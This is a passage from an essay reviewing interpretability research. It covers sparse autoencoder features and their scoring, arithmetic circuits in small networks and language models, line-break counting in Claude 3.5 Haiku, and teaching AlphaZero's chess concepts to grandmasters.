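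These scores come close to the definition of an interpretable feature, with a language model in place of the human reader. Yet they can fail to reflect absorption, which is a serious problem. When Bussmann and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe and grade 1,000 features per dictionary, nested and ordinary dictionaries scored about the same, despite an almost tenfold difference in absorption. The test texts may have contained too few of the exceptions. A description such as "starts with S" can score well if the texts don't include an exception such as "short".

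In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether high interpretability scores show that a language model has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version was the model before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and some of these kept the trained table that converts tokens into vectors. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model described the features and graded the descriptions by fuzzing.

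In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models' features. The main exception was the smallest models, whose random versions did worse. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so the same word produced a different input each time it appeared. The scores then fell to near chance, which shows that the grading responds to something real.

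A feature may respond to the text itself. A network with random weights still produces a similar pattern each time the word "short" appears, and an autoencoder can assign a feature to that pattern. The feature should get a high readability score because it is easy to describe and its responses are easy to predict, but it reveals nothing about what the model learned.

Heap and colleagues therefore added a rough measure of how abstract each feature was, the entropy of its activation across different tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "short" scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words scores 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features group many words under a common theme. In the random models, it generally stayed low.

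This fits the idea from the 2013 review that deeper layers of a trained network are more abstract. But high entropy is not enough to show abstraction, because the control with random noise also had high entropy. A feature can respond to many different words whether or not they share a theme, so the entropy and readability scores are more informative together than alone.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. In some versions they fixed each feature's direction at a random value or let it move only slightly. In another they fixed the encoder's weights, so training could adjust only each feature's activation threshold and the direction it contributed when active. On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted versions scored 0.87 for descriptions, compared with 0.90 for normal training. Scores were also close on tests of how well single features tracked chosen concepts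 (0.69 restricted, 0.72 normal) and of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 and 0.72).

The result is a smaller problem for anyone who only wants readable features. Even when the decoder's directions are random, the encoder can learn which texts activate each feature, and the description is about those texts. In the version where the directions could move, each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a turn of up to 37 degrees and leaves plenty of room for learning. But the experiment shows that a high score cannot establish that a dictionary contains the units the language model uses. A language model's features might match human concepts in these tests because text is full of things that people have words for.

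### Features that are active much of the time

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to produce features that are rarely active, but some respond to 10% to 50% of tokens. The examples that activate these features most strongly often have no obvious theme, and researchers suspected that the features were errors in training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that many of them reflect something in the language model.

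They took the directions of all the dense features, those active on more than 10% of tokens, removed them from Gemma's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Almost no dense features appeared. When they removed the same number of sparser features instead, dense features still appeared. Dense features also tended to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Since a feature's activation cannot be negative, an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

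The researchers found simple descriptions for some dense features. One kind tracks how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Another makes the model more or less likely to produce tokens that begin with a certain letter. For one such feature, active on 16% of tokens, 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most began with R. The texts that activate this feature might look unrelated, because the pattern is in which tokens the model is likely to produce next.

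Other dense features are harder to interpret because their meaning seems to depend on the text. In one passage, a pair of features in a middle layer appeared to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair appeared to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by strengthening one feature and letting the model continue the text. A language model then judged which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For this pair, it rated 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage and 71% when they came from other passages.

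One explanation is that the features track whichever topic is under discussion, somewhat as "this" and "that" refer to different things in different conversations. If so, a person can understand what the features do without being able to give them a fixed label such as "casino". Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the features instead represent some very general property that nobody has found a way to describe.

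A third group of features lies mostly in directions that have little direct influence on the next word. Readers can't make much sense of the tokens that activate these features or the tokens they promote. But one pair was strongly correlated with the model's uncertainty about what comes next, and removing it changed that uncertainty. The change was much smaller when the researchers stopped the model from rescaling its activations, so the pair seems to work through that rescaling. Uncertainty is a familiar human concept, but someone reading only the activating texts would probably have missed it. These features were hard to interpret partly because researchers were looking at the wrong evidence, which is a separate problem from a mismatch in abstraction.

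### Groups that people assemble by hand

Splitting and absorption are especially troublesome when researchers want to explain a single answer, because dozens of narrow features may contribute to it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. The features came from cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but reproduce a model's processing steps instead of its activations. To make the graphs readable, the researchers grouped related features by hand into "supernodes".

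In one example, the prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph had supernodes for "capital", for saying the name of a capital and for Texas. These suggested that the model produced "Austin" in two steps, first going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital.

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) object that much of the human meaning in such a graph comes from the researchers who made it, who decide which features belong together, how broad each group should be and what to call it. Pafla and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls an inscription error, in which people impose their own categories on a system and then read them back "as if that constituted an independent empirical discovery".

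The objection applies to the level of abstraction. Suppose a graph contains separate features for Houston, Texan law and the word "Texas". A researcher could combine them into one group, keep the city apart or add features for neighbouring states. If she chooses "Texas" because she would explain the answer at that level herself, she can't cite the graph as evidence that the model uses human levels of abstraction.

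She can, however, check her choice by intervening on the model. If the group stands for Texas, suppressing it should make "Austin" less likely, and replacing it with a group for California should make "Sacramento" more likely. Anthropic's researchers used tests of this general kind to validate the connections in their graphs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* sets out three questions for individual features that work equally well for groups:

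- **Necessity.** Does removing it remove the concept from the model's answers?
- **Sufficiency.** Does activating it alone produce the behaviour that goes with the concept?
- **Specificity.** Does it affect that concept and nothing else?

Testing the specificity of an intervention can also show whether a group of features is labeled at the right level of detail. If suppressing the "Texas" group also disrupts answers about Oklahoma, the group is broader than its name. The experiment can show that a grouping proposed by a person is wrong, but it cannot reveal a grouping that nobody thought of or show that a successful grouping is the only one that would pass.

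When an intervention works in a substitute model built from transcoder features, researchers also need to confirm that it works in the original language model. The substitute can match the original exactly on a given prompt, but only if researchers copy over the original's attention patterns and add corrections for the remaining errors. Without these steps, the substitute for an 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of the prompts.

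Pafla and colleagues think an explanation should give people something they can use, so even a group that passed every test would not satisfy them. They describe a clinic that adds up points for a patient with chest pain and refers anyone who scores at least 2 to a specialist the same day. A patient over 65 with an abnormal heart trace scores 1.5. When a blood test comes back positive, a nurse changes one entry and the score rises to 2.5. Everyone can see why the decision changed, partly because the entries are categories the staff already work with. This supports the claim that matching human concepts helps, but the clarity also depends heavily on having only a few concepts and a simple rule for combining them.

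By contrast, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, whose senior advisers include the 2013 review's first author, Yoshua Bengio, does not require a concept to be readable. A feature that fits no group or label could still be a concept, but only if it carried the same information each time. It remains uncertain whether this is true of the dense features whose meaning seems to change from passage to passage.

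The definition keeps human levels of abstraction out of the search, but it makes the results harder to check. To test a feature's specificity, researchers need an independent way to tell which effects belong to the concept. Ordinary knowledge of geography is enough for "Texas", but a concept that people lack would require another standard, such as a mathematical description of the task. The survey notes that such concepts remain underexplored, and it advises researchers to present sparse autoencoder features as one valid approximation among several, not as the model's true units.

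## Networks understood through units people do not use

Arithmetic offers such a standard, because mathematicians can state exactly what a sum requires. Researchers have explained how several networks add numbers, and their explanations rely on waves and circles that hardly anyone thinks of when adding. These cases are mainly relevant to the claim that a network must match human concepts to be interpretable.

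### Adding numbers on a circle

In modular addition, numbers start again from 0 when they reach a fixed value *p*, much as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers this way with *p* = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it began to get nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

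Nanda and colleagues examined the trained weights and concluded that the network works as follows:

1. It turns each number *a* into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for a few whole numbers *k*, called frequencies. These are the coordinates of a clock hand that makes *k* full turns as *a* goes from 0 to *p*.
2. It combines the values for *a* and *b* using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The results depend only on *a + b*.
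3. It scores each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) over its frequencies, and chooses the answer with the highest score.

For the right answer, *a + b − c* is a multiple of *p*, so every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines partly cancel. Suppose *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, so the right answer is 8 − 7 = 1, and the network uses frequencies 1, 2 and 3.

| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Score |
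|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The wrong answers tie because, for each of them, the cosines for *k* = 0 to 6 add up to 0. The cosine for *k* = 0 is 1, so the other six add up to −1. Those six form three pairs of equal values, so one cosine from each pair gives a sum of −0.5.

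The real network used only five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why one frequency is not enough, using the sum 55 + 71, which is 13 when *p* = 113. A cosine is nearly flat around its peak, so with *k* = 1 alone the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours, 12 and 14, would score 0.998. If the network's five frequencies count equally, 13 scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

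These features group numbers in a way people have little reason to use. At frequency 14, adding 8 moves the hand almost exactly one full turn, so the hand points in nearly the same direction for 5, 13 and 21, but in nearly opposite directions for 5 and 9. For 433 of the network's 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. Anyone who has such a neuron's formula can predict roughly how it will respond to a new pair of numbers, so the neuron is interpretable even though it has no everyday name.

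### Testing the explanation by removing parts

Nanda and colleagues checked their account by replacing or removing parts of the network and measuring its loss, which is lower when the network assigns higher probability to the right answers. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
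| Keep only the five frequencies in the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions that carry the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

The differences among the first four rows hardly matter, since the network is almost perfect in all of them. In the last row, without the sines and cosines, it does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. The formula in step 3 explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

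The explanation also let researchers detect gradual progress that the network's answers did not show. Nanda and colleagues tracked how well the network would perform with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it would perform without them. The mechanism formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. Performance improved suddenly afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, other researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a more efficient general one. They correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising when it continues training on too little data.

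The result has held up in later work. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) repeated the removal test on networks that add and subtract in several artificial languages. Five frequency components were enough to preserve each successful network's solution and were necessary for it to perform well.

### Different algorithms for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in a network's design can lead it to learn a different algorithm. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. They trained similar networks with *p* = 59, and in some they held attention constant, so the network could not vary how much it drew on each input. These networks still placed the numbers on circles, but they appeared to use a different algorithm, called the Pizza.

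A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on *a + b*. Its distance from the centre depends on *a − b*, and this causes a problem. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall at the centre even though the sums differ. The score for each frequency is therefore

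|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The first factor is close to zero when two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. One network was right 33% of the time with a single circle and 91% with three.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who had tested only the Clock formula might have considered that a good fit. A human account can therefore fit a network fairly well and still describe the wrong algorithm, so researchers need to compare it with other accounts.

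Many networks fitted neither description. Among networks that reached perfect accuracy on new pairs, only 34% of those with one layer had circular representations by a strict criterion, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

Even the distinction between Clock and Pizza is now disputed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined Zhong and colleagues' example of each. For a single frequency, the inputs to the neurons formed the same disc in both, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed nearly the same pattern whether or not their attention was fixed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible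 in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Nanda and colleagues' removal tests don't settle the dispute, because they show that the network computes and needs the waves in *a + b*, but not exactly how it produces them.

The disagreement shrinks at a higher level of abstraction. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares all these networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group of numbers that are alike at that frequency, and several frequencies together identify one number. The paper's theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with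 the logarithm of *p*, and experiments with a wide range of values agreed.

Clock and Pizza would then be two ways of carrying out one algorithm, somewhat as two different programs can both sort a list. Whether two networks "do the same thing" depends on how much detail people choose to include in the account. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) note that the field has no precise definition of a valid interpretation. They propose a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first specifying what it is. A single human account of modular addition seems able to cover many networks only if it leaves out how each network combines its inputs.

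### Sums in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, have structure similar to that of small networks trained only to add. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and each model answered between 77% and 98% correctly.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes the representation of a number *a* as a "generalised helix", which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Position along the line corresponds roughly to the size of the number. The numbers 7, 17, 27 and 37 share the same place on the circle of period 10, and the component of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

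Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix description by giving GPT-J an addition problem and replacing its representation of the first number with that of a different number. They measured how much this raised the score of the new answer. The other number's real activations raised it by 8.34, and a nine-term helix formula raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. The directions in which the activations vary most gave an increase of 6.13, and a polynomial gave 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition, but it did worse than those directions on three other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5.

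Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that GPT-J uses a form of the Clock. Its middle layers turn the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a + b*, and later layers convert this into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the sums, and using formulas to approximate those neurons' inputs gave roughly 75% of the performance achieved with the real values. However, they could not isolate the crucial step that creates the helix for *a + b*. They also found weaker evidence for the method in Llama3.1-8B and suggested that it may be one of several methods that models use.

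In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already explained arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models in much more ordinary terms. They argued that the models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics". One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and makes those results more likely. The parts of the model they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on arithmetic, and they matched 91% of the most important neurons to some human-readable type of rule. The 91% figure is generous, because they chose the types after looking at the neurons and counted a neuron as a match if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with those expected under the rule.

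*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats periodic and digit-based accounts of how networks add as opposing camps, but they may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to *a + b* with a period of 10 could equally be described as detecting sums that end in 4. The second description uses everyday words, while the first shows what the neuron has in common with neurons of period 2 or 5. The main disagreement is over whether the neurons together carry out one algorithm.

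*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model also represents the months as a circle, a familiar structure that could mislead people into expecting it to move six steps round the circle instead. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Just 28 neurons in one layer did the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

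This also explained some of the model's mistakes. For month questions the model got wrong, copying the activations into a sum revealed the correct total 63% of the time, so the error often occurred when the model converted the total to a month. But to steer the model with the periodic features alone, Feucht and colleagues had to amplify them tenfold, which suggests that those features are only part of the mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) adds that the addition circuit consists of several parallel computations, each ambiguous by itself.

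Periodic patterns are weak evidence unless researchers also intervene. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in how often numbers occur in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same data, but a linear probe could not recover a number's last digit from the LSTM at all. Fu and colleagues proved that such a peak is necessary but not sufficient for the probe to succeed. They include Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred too much from peaks, which seems unfair given the removal tests.

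### Counting characters along a curve

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains, how many are left and whether the next word fits.

The model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, which Gurnee and colleagues call a manifold. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in these averages. A linear probe recovers the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the model does not store it along a straight line. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts clearly apart, and a separate direction for each count would require far more dimensions. Ten features from a sparse dictionary cover overlapping stretches of the curve, such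 as 35 to 55 characters.

The model represents the width of the line on a second curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that the two line up when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this at different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters remaining. Later layers place this estimate and the length of the next word at right angles to each other, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

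Interventions supported the account. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where a new line was due. In one example, the line was 42 characters long and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Replacing the model's representation of 42 with its representation of another count changed whether it started a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their explanation to mislead the model. They noticed that in computer code some of the counting heads attend to the symbol "@@" as well as to line breaks. When they inserted "@@" into the ordinary sentence without changing the line's length, the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had only a moderate effect. Using the explanation to find an unexpected mistake supports it more strongly than fitting it to existing data would.

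The researchers needed more than the features to find this mechanism. They first tried probes and interventions without the dictionary, but made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. The dictionary then gave them dozens of features vaguely related to line breaks, which they could tell apart only by testing them on specially constructed text. They say an explanation that stops at such a list carries a "complexity tax", because the curve describes the same computation more simply.

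Their account is also incomplete, because they did not study how the model combines earlier lines to estimate the width, how it handles uncertainty or what it does with words of several tokens. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) examined line breaking in another set of models and found that an idealised helix fitted the base model's representations poorly over counts from 20 to 300 (R² = 0.18). Removing the helix had little effect at shorter widths but caused larger errors as lines grew longer. A simple curve may therefore describe the representations only within a limited range.

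### Whether these are human concepts after all

Someone who thinks representations must match human levels of abstraction can reply that sines and cosines are human concepts. Mathematicians have used them for centuries, and Nanda and colleagues could recognise them in a network's weights because they had studied mathematics. On this view, features only need to match concepts that some people use, and those people may be a small group of specialists.

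This reply saves the claim by making it much weaker. Nobody naturally groups 5 with 13 and 21, so the claim is no longer about the level of abstraction at which most people form concepts. If every feature that a specialist can define counts as a match, the claim is again nearly true by definition.

The Pizza is a problem even for the weaker claim. Zhong and colleagues call it "previously undescribed", so there was no existing concept for the network to match, and McCracken and colleagues had to define a new kind of group, the "approximate coset", for their theory. But both teams built these ideas from averages, circles and remainders, which they already understood. Readers seem to need familiar parts from which to build a description, rather than a ready-made concept for each feature.

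The language models are weaker evidence than modular addition against the claim that representations must match human levels of abstraction to be interpretable. People already use the quantities these models represent, such as the number of characters left in a line or the number 14, and only the encoding is strange. A reader can largely ignore the curve when identifying what the model is tracking, but needs it to explain how the model compares two counts.

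None of these studies asked outside readers to predict how a feature would respond. Interventions can show that an explanation is true of the network, but not that anyone besides its discoverers can use it. A volunteer without much mathematics might predict a frequency-14 neuron's responses no better with its formula than without it.

The tasks were also unusually easy to analyse. Nanda and colleagues could run every possible input and knew the right answer to each, but they still needed a great deal of manual work to explain one small network. Gurnee and colleagues could vary the length of a line, and they warn that their approach becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to express as a number. For example, a researcher who finds an unfamiliar feature in a model that detects sarcasm has no formula for sarcasm to compare it with.

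## Teaching people concepts that only the network had

A researcher who has no word or formula for a feature may still be able to learn the concept behind it. Most interpretability work changes the network or improves the description of its features, and leaves the reader's concepts as they are. A few researchers have instead tried to teach people what a network has learned. If they succeed, a mismatch between a network's concepts and a reader's need not be permanent.

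Been Kim, who studies interpretability at Google DeepMind, pictures the mismatch as two overlapping circles, H for what people represent and M for what machines represent. The overlap, M∩H, contains shared concepts, while H−M contains those only people have and M−H those only machines have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue that most interpretability research covers only the overlap. Their main example from M−H is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a very strong move that surprised Lee and the commentators.

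Kim's picture shows which concepts people and networks have, but not how fine-grained those concepts are or how they relate to each other. It also puts all people in one circle, although chess players have concepts, such as "fork", that beginners lack.

### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

Networks may share our concepts simply because they learn from human labels and text. AlphaZero learned only from its own games, so McGrath and colleagues could test whether human concepts appear without human examples.

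For each chess position, they recorded the activations *z* of one layer, a list of 16,384 numbers, and calculated the value *c* of a human concept. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety and the mobility of the pieces. The researchers defined another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. For concepts with numerical values, they trained a linear probe by choosing weights *w* and an offset *b* to minimise the average of

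(w·z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

and they used a similar method for yes-or-no concepts. The penalty limits how many activations the probe can use, which makes it harder for the probe to work out the concept by itself.

The researchers trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. They repeated this for 20 layers at many stages of AlphaZero's training, to find when and where each concept became readable. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw board, on the untrained network and on random targets.

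Many concepts were hard to read until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, the probes' accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and levelled off at around the tenth. The probe at that depth explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score of a position from step 64,000 onward.

McGrath and colleagues also used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions. After 128,000 training steps, the piece values they inferred approached the conventional ones, in which a queen is worth far more than a knight. Material mattered first, and king safety and mobility became important later. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results, described a similar order.

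Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since anything that plays chess well has to keep track of checks and captures. But AlphaZero also came to represent something close to king safety, which is not in the rules. It learned openings differently from people, who began with a strong preference for one opening move and gradually adopted more, while AlphaZero began with all of them and narrowed its choice. Separate training runs also differed in one well-known opening, where two runs strongly favoured one reply for Black and two favoured another, although experts consider the replies about equally good.

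McGrath and colleagues warn that an accurate probe shows only a correlation, so the network may instead represent something that usually accompanies the concept. No threshold score establishes that a concept is present, and low scores are ambiguous too. If the network represents a threatened queen at whichever square it occupies, a sparse probe may use only the squares where players often capture queens and miss the rest. Interventions would be more informative, but it is hard to change one chess concept at a time. For example, moving a pinned queen out of danger exposes the king to check.

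The probes' errors could reveal real differences between how AlphaZero and Stockfish evaluate positions. In each of the 12 most extreme cases where the probe rated White's position too highly, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search looks further ahead during an exchange of pieces, so its scoring formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network seems to look ahead a little. The two evaluations therefore differ partly because each has to fit a different kind of search.

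When researchers decomposed AlphaZero's activations without choosing concepts in advance, they could not explain most of the patterns they found in later layers. Some of these patterns might be concepts that only the network has, or they might be familiar concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, developed a way to search for concepts that only the network had, without naming them first. They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The better move in such a position probably depends on something the program learned late.

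AlphaZero's search explores many possible continuations from a position. The researchers compared the line it judged best with worse lines that branched off at different points. Let z⁺ₜ be a layer's activations after *t* moves of the best line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ the activations at the same depth in a worse line that branches off at move *j*. They looked for the vector *v* with the smallest ‖v‖₁ for which

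v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ

for every *t* and *j* they considered. If one neuron is more active throughout the best line than in any of the others, *v* can point along that neuron alone. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. A vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so the calculation also needs a margin or a fixed scale to rule it out.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, tested the general method on concepts that already had names. For puzzles grouped by strategic theme, the conditions held for about 92% of new examples in one late layer. Shifting AlphaZero's activations slightly towards a theme's vector *v* could also help it solve puzzles on that theme.

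The researchers next tested whether each unnamed concept could be taught. They collected positions, called prototypes, that satisfied a vector's conditions. Their student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

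Students learned more from a concept's prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, even when the test used random positions. They may therefore have learned about chess in general from the prototypes, as well as the particular concept.

The final filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues passed positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and calculated a set of basis directions for each, uʰ and uᵃ. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector more accurately than the human ones did:

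min_β ‖v − Σβᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σγᵢuᵢᵃ‖² > 0

This had to hold for every number of directions tested. The filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

This measure compares the positions that arise in games, which may not reflect everything players know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent, and the filter could classify it as novel.

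### Lessons for four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player got a different set of three or four concepts. The players first chose moves for one set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally chose moves for new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each test had about four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

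| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16 better than 7 out of 15.

The statistical evidence is weaker than reported. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error was 0.12, but results this mixed imply at least 0.3. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

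A larger problem is that the study reports no control group. The comparison with random positions involved only the AI student. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some concepts, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues think such experienced players are less susceptible to this, since they routinely look for unusual ideas, but the study can't rule it out. The researchers could have tested for this effect by giving some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts before the final test.

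The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. They may have understood the idea without trusting it enough to play it.

Even a clear improvement would not show that the players had grasped a concept in the sense that matters for interpretability. They chose moves, but nobody asked them to say what the puzzles had in common or to predict which new positions would fit the vector *v*. Schut and colleagues concede that the common element in their own examples is not immediately clear. Players might learn to find such moves without being able to describe the concept. The researchers could test for understanding by mixing new prototypes of a concept with other difficult positions and asking the players to pick out the prototypes.

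These concepts can be close to existing ones. In one example, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, provokes a small pawn move and then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached directly. The grandmaster moved it straight there. The detour helps because the pawn move weakens Black's king, which lets White sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but a queen sacrifice prepared in this way for long-term advantage was unusual. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the same player went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

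Another player did worse on a concept that involved giving up material to gain space. In the first test, the player found AlphaZero's pawn advance but missed some finer points of the plan. In the second, the player considered a similar advance but rejected it. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives more weight than people do to space and active pieces, and less to material and the king's safety. It also plans for perfect opponents and never gets tired, so some of its plans may be sound but impractical for a human player.

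The study therefore provides some evidence that experts can learn from examples to use a network's ideas, even when those ideas were not part of their vocabulary. It provides much less evidence about whether people could learn every machine-only concept. The filters had removed concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn quickly, and the players were among the best in the world. The concepts also seemed to be new combinations of familiar parts, like the explanations of modular addition.

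### Whether deep layers hold alien concepts

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They probed four of its 18 layers for six human concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge. In layers 2 to 5, the best type of probe was right about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy was typically 50–65%, where guessing would give about 50%.

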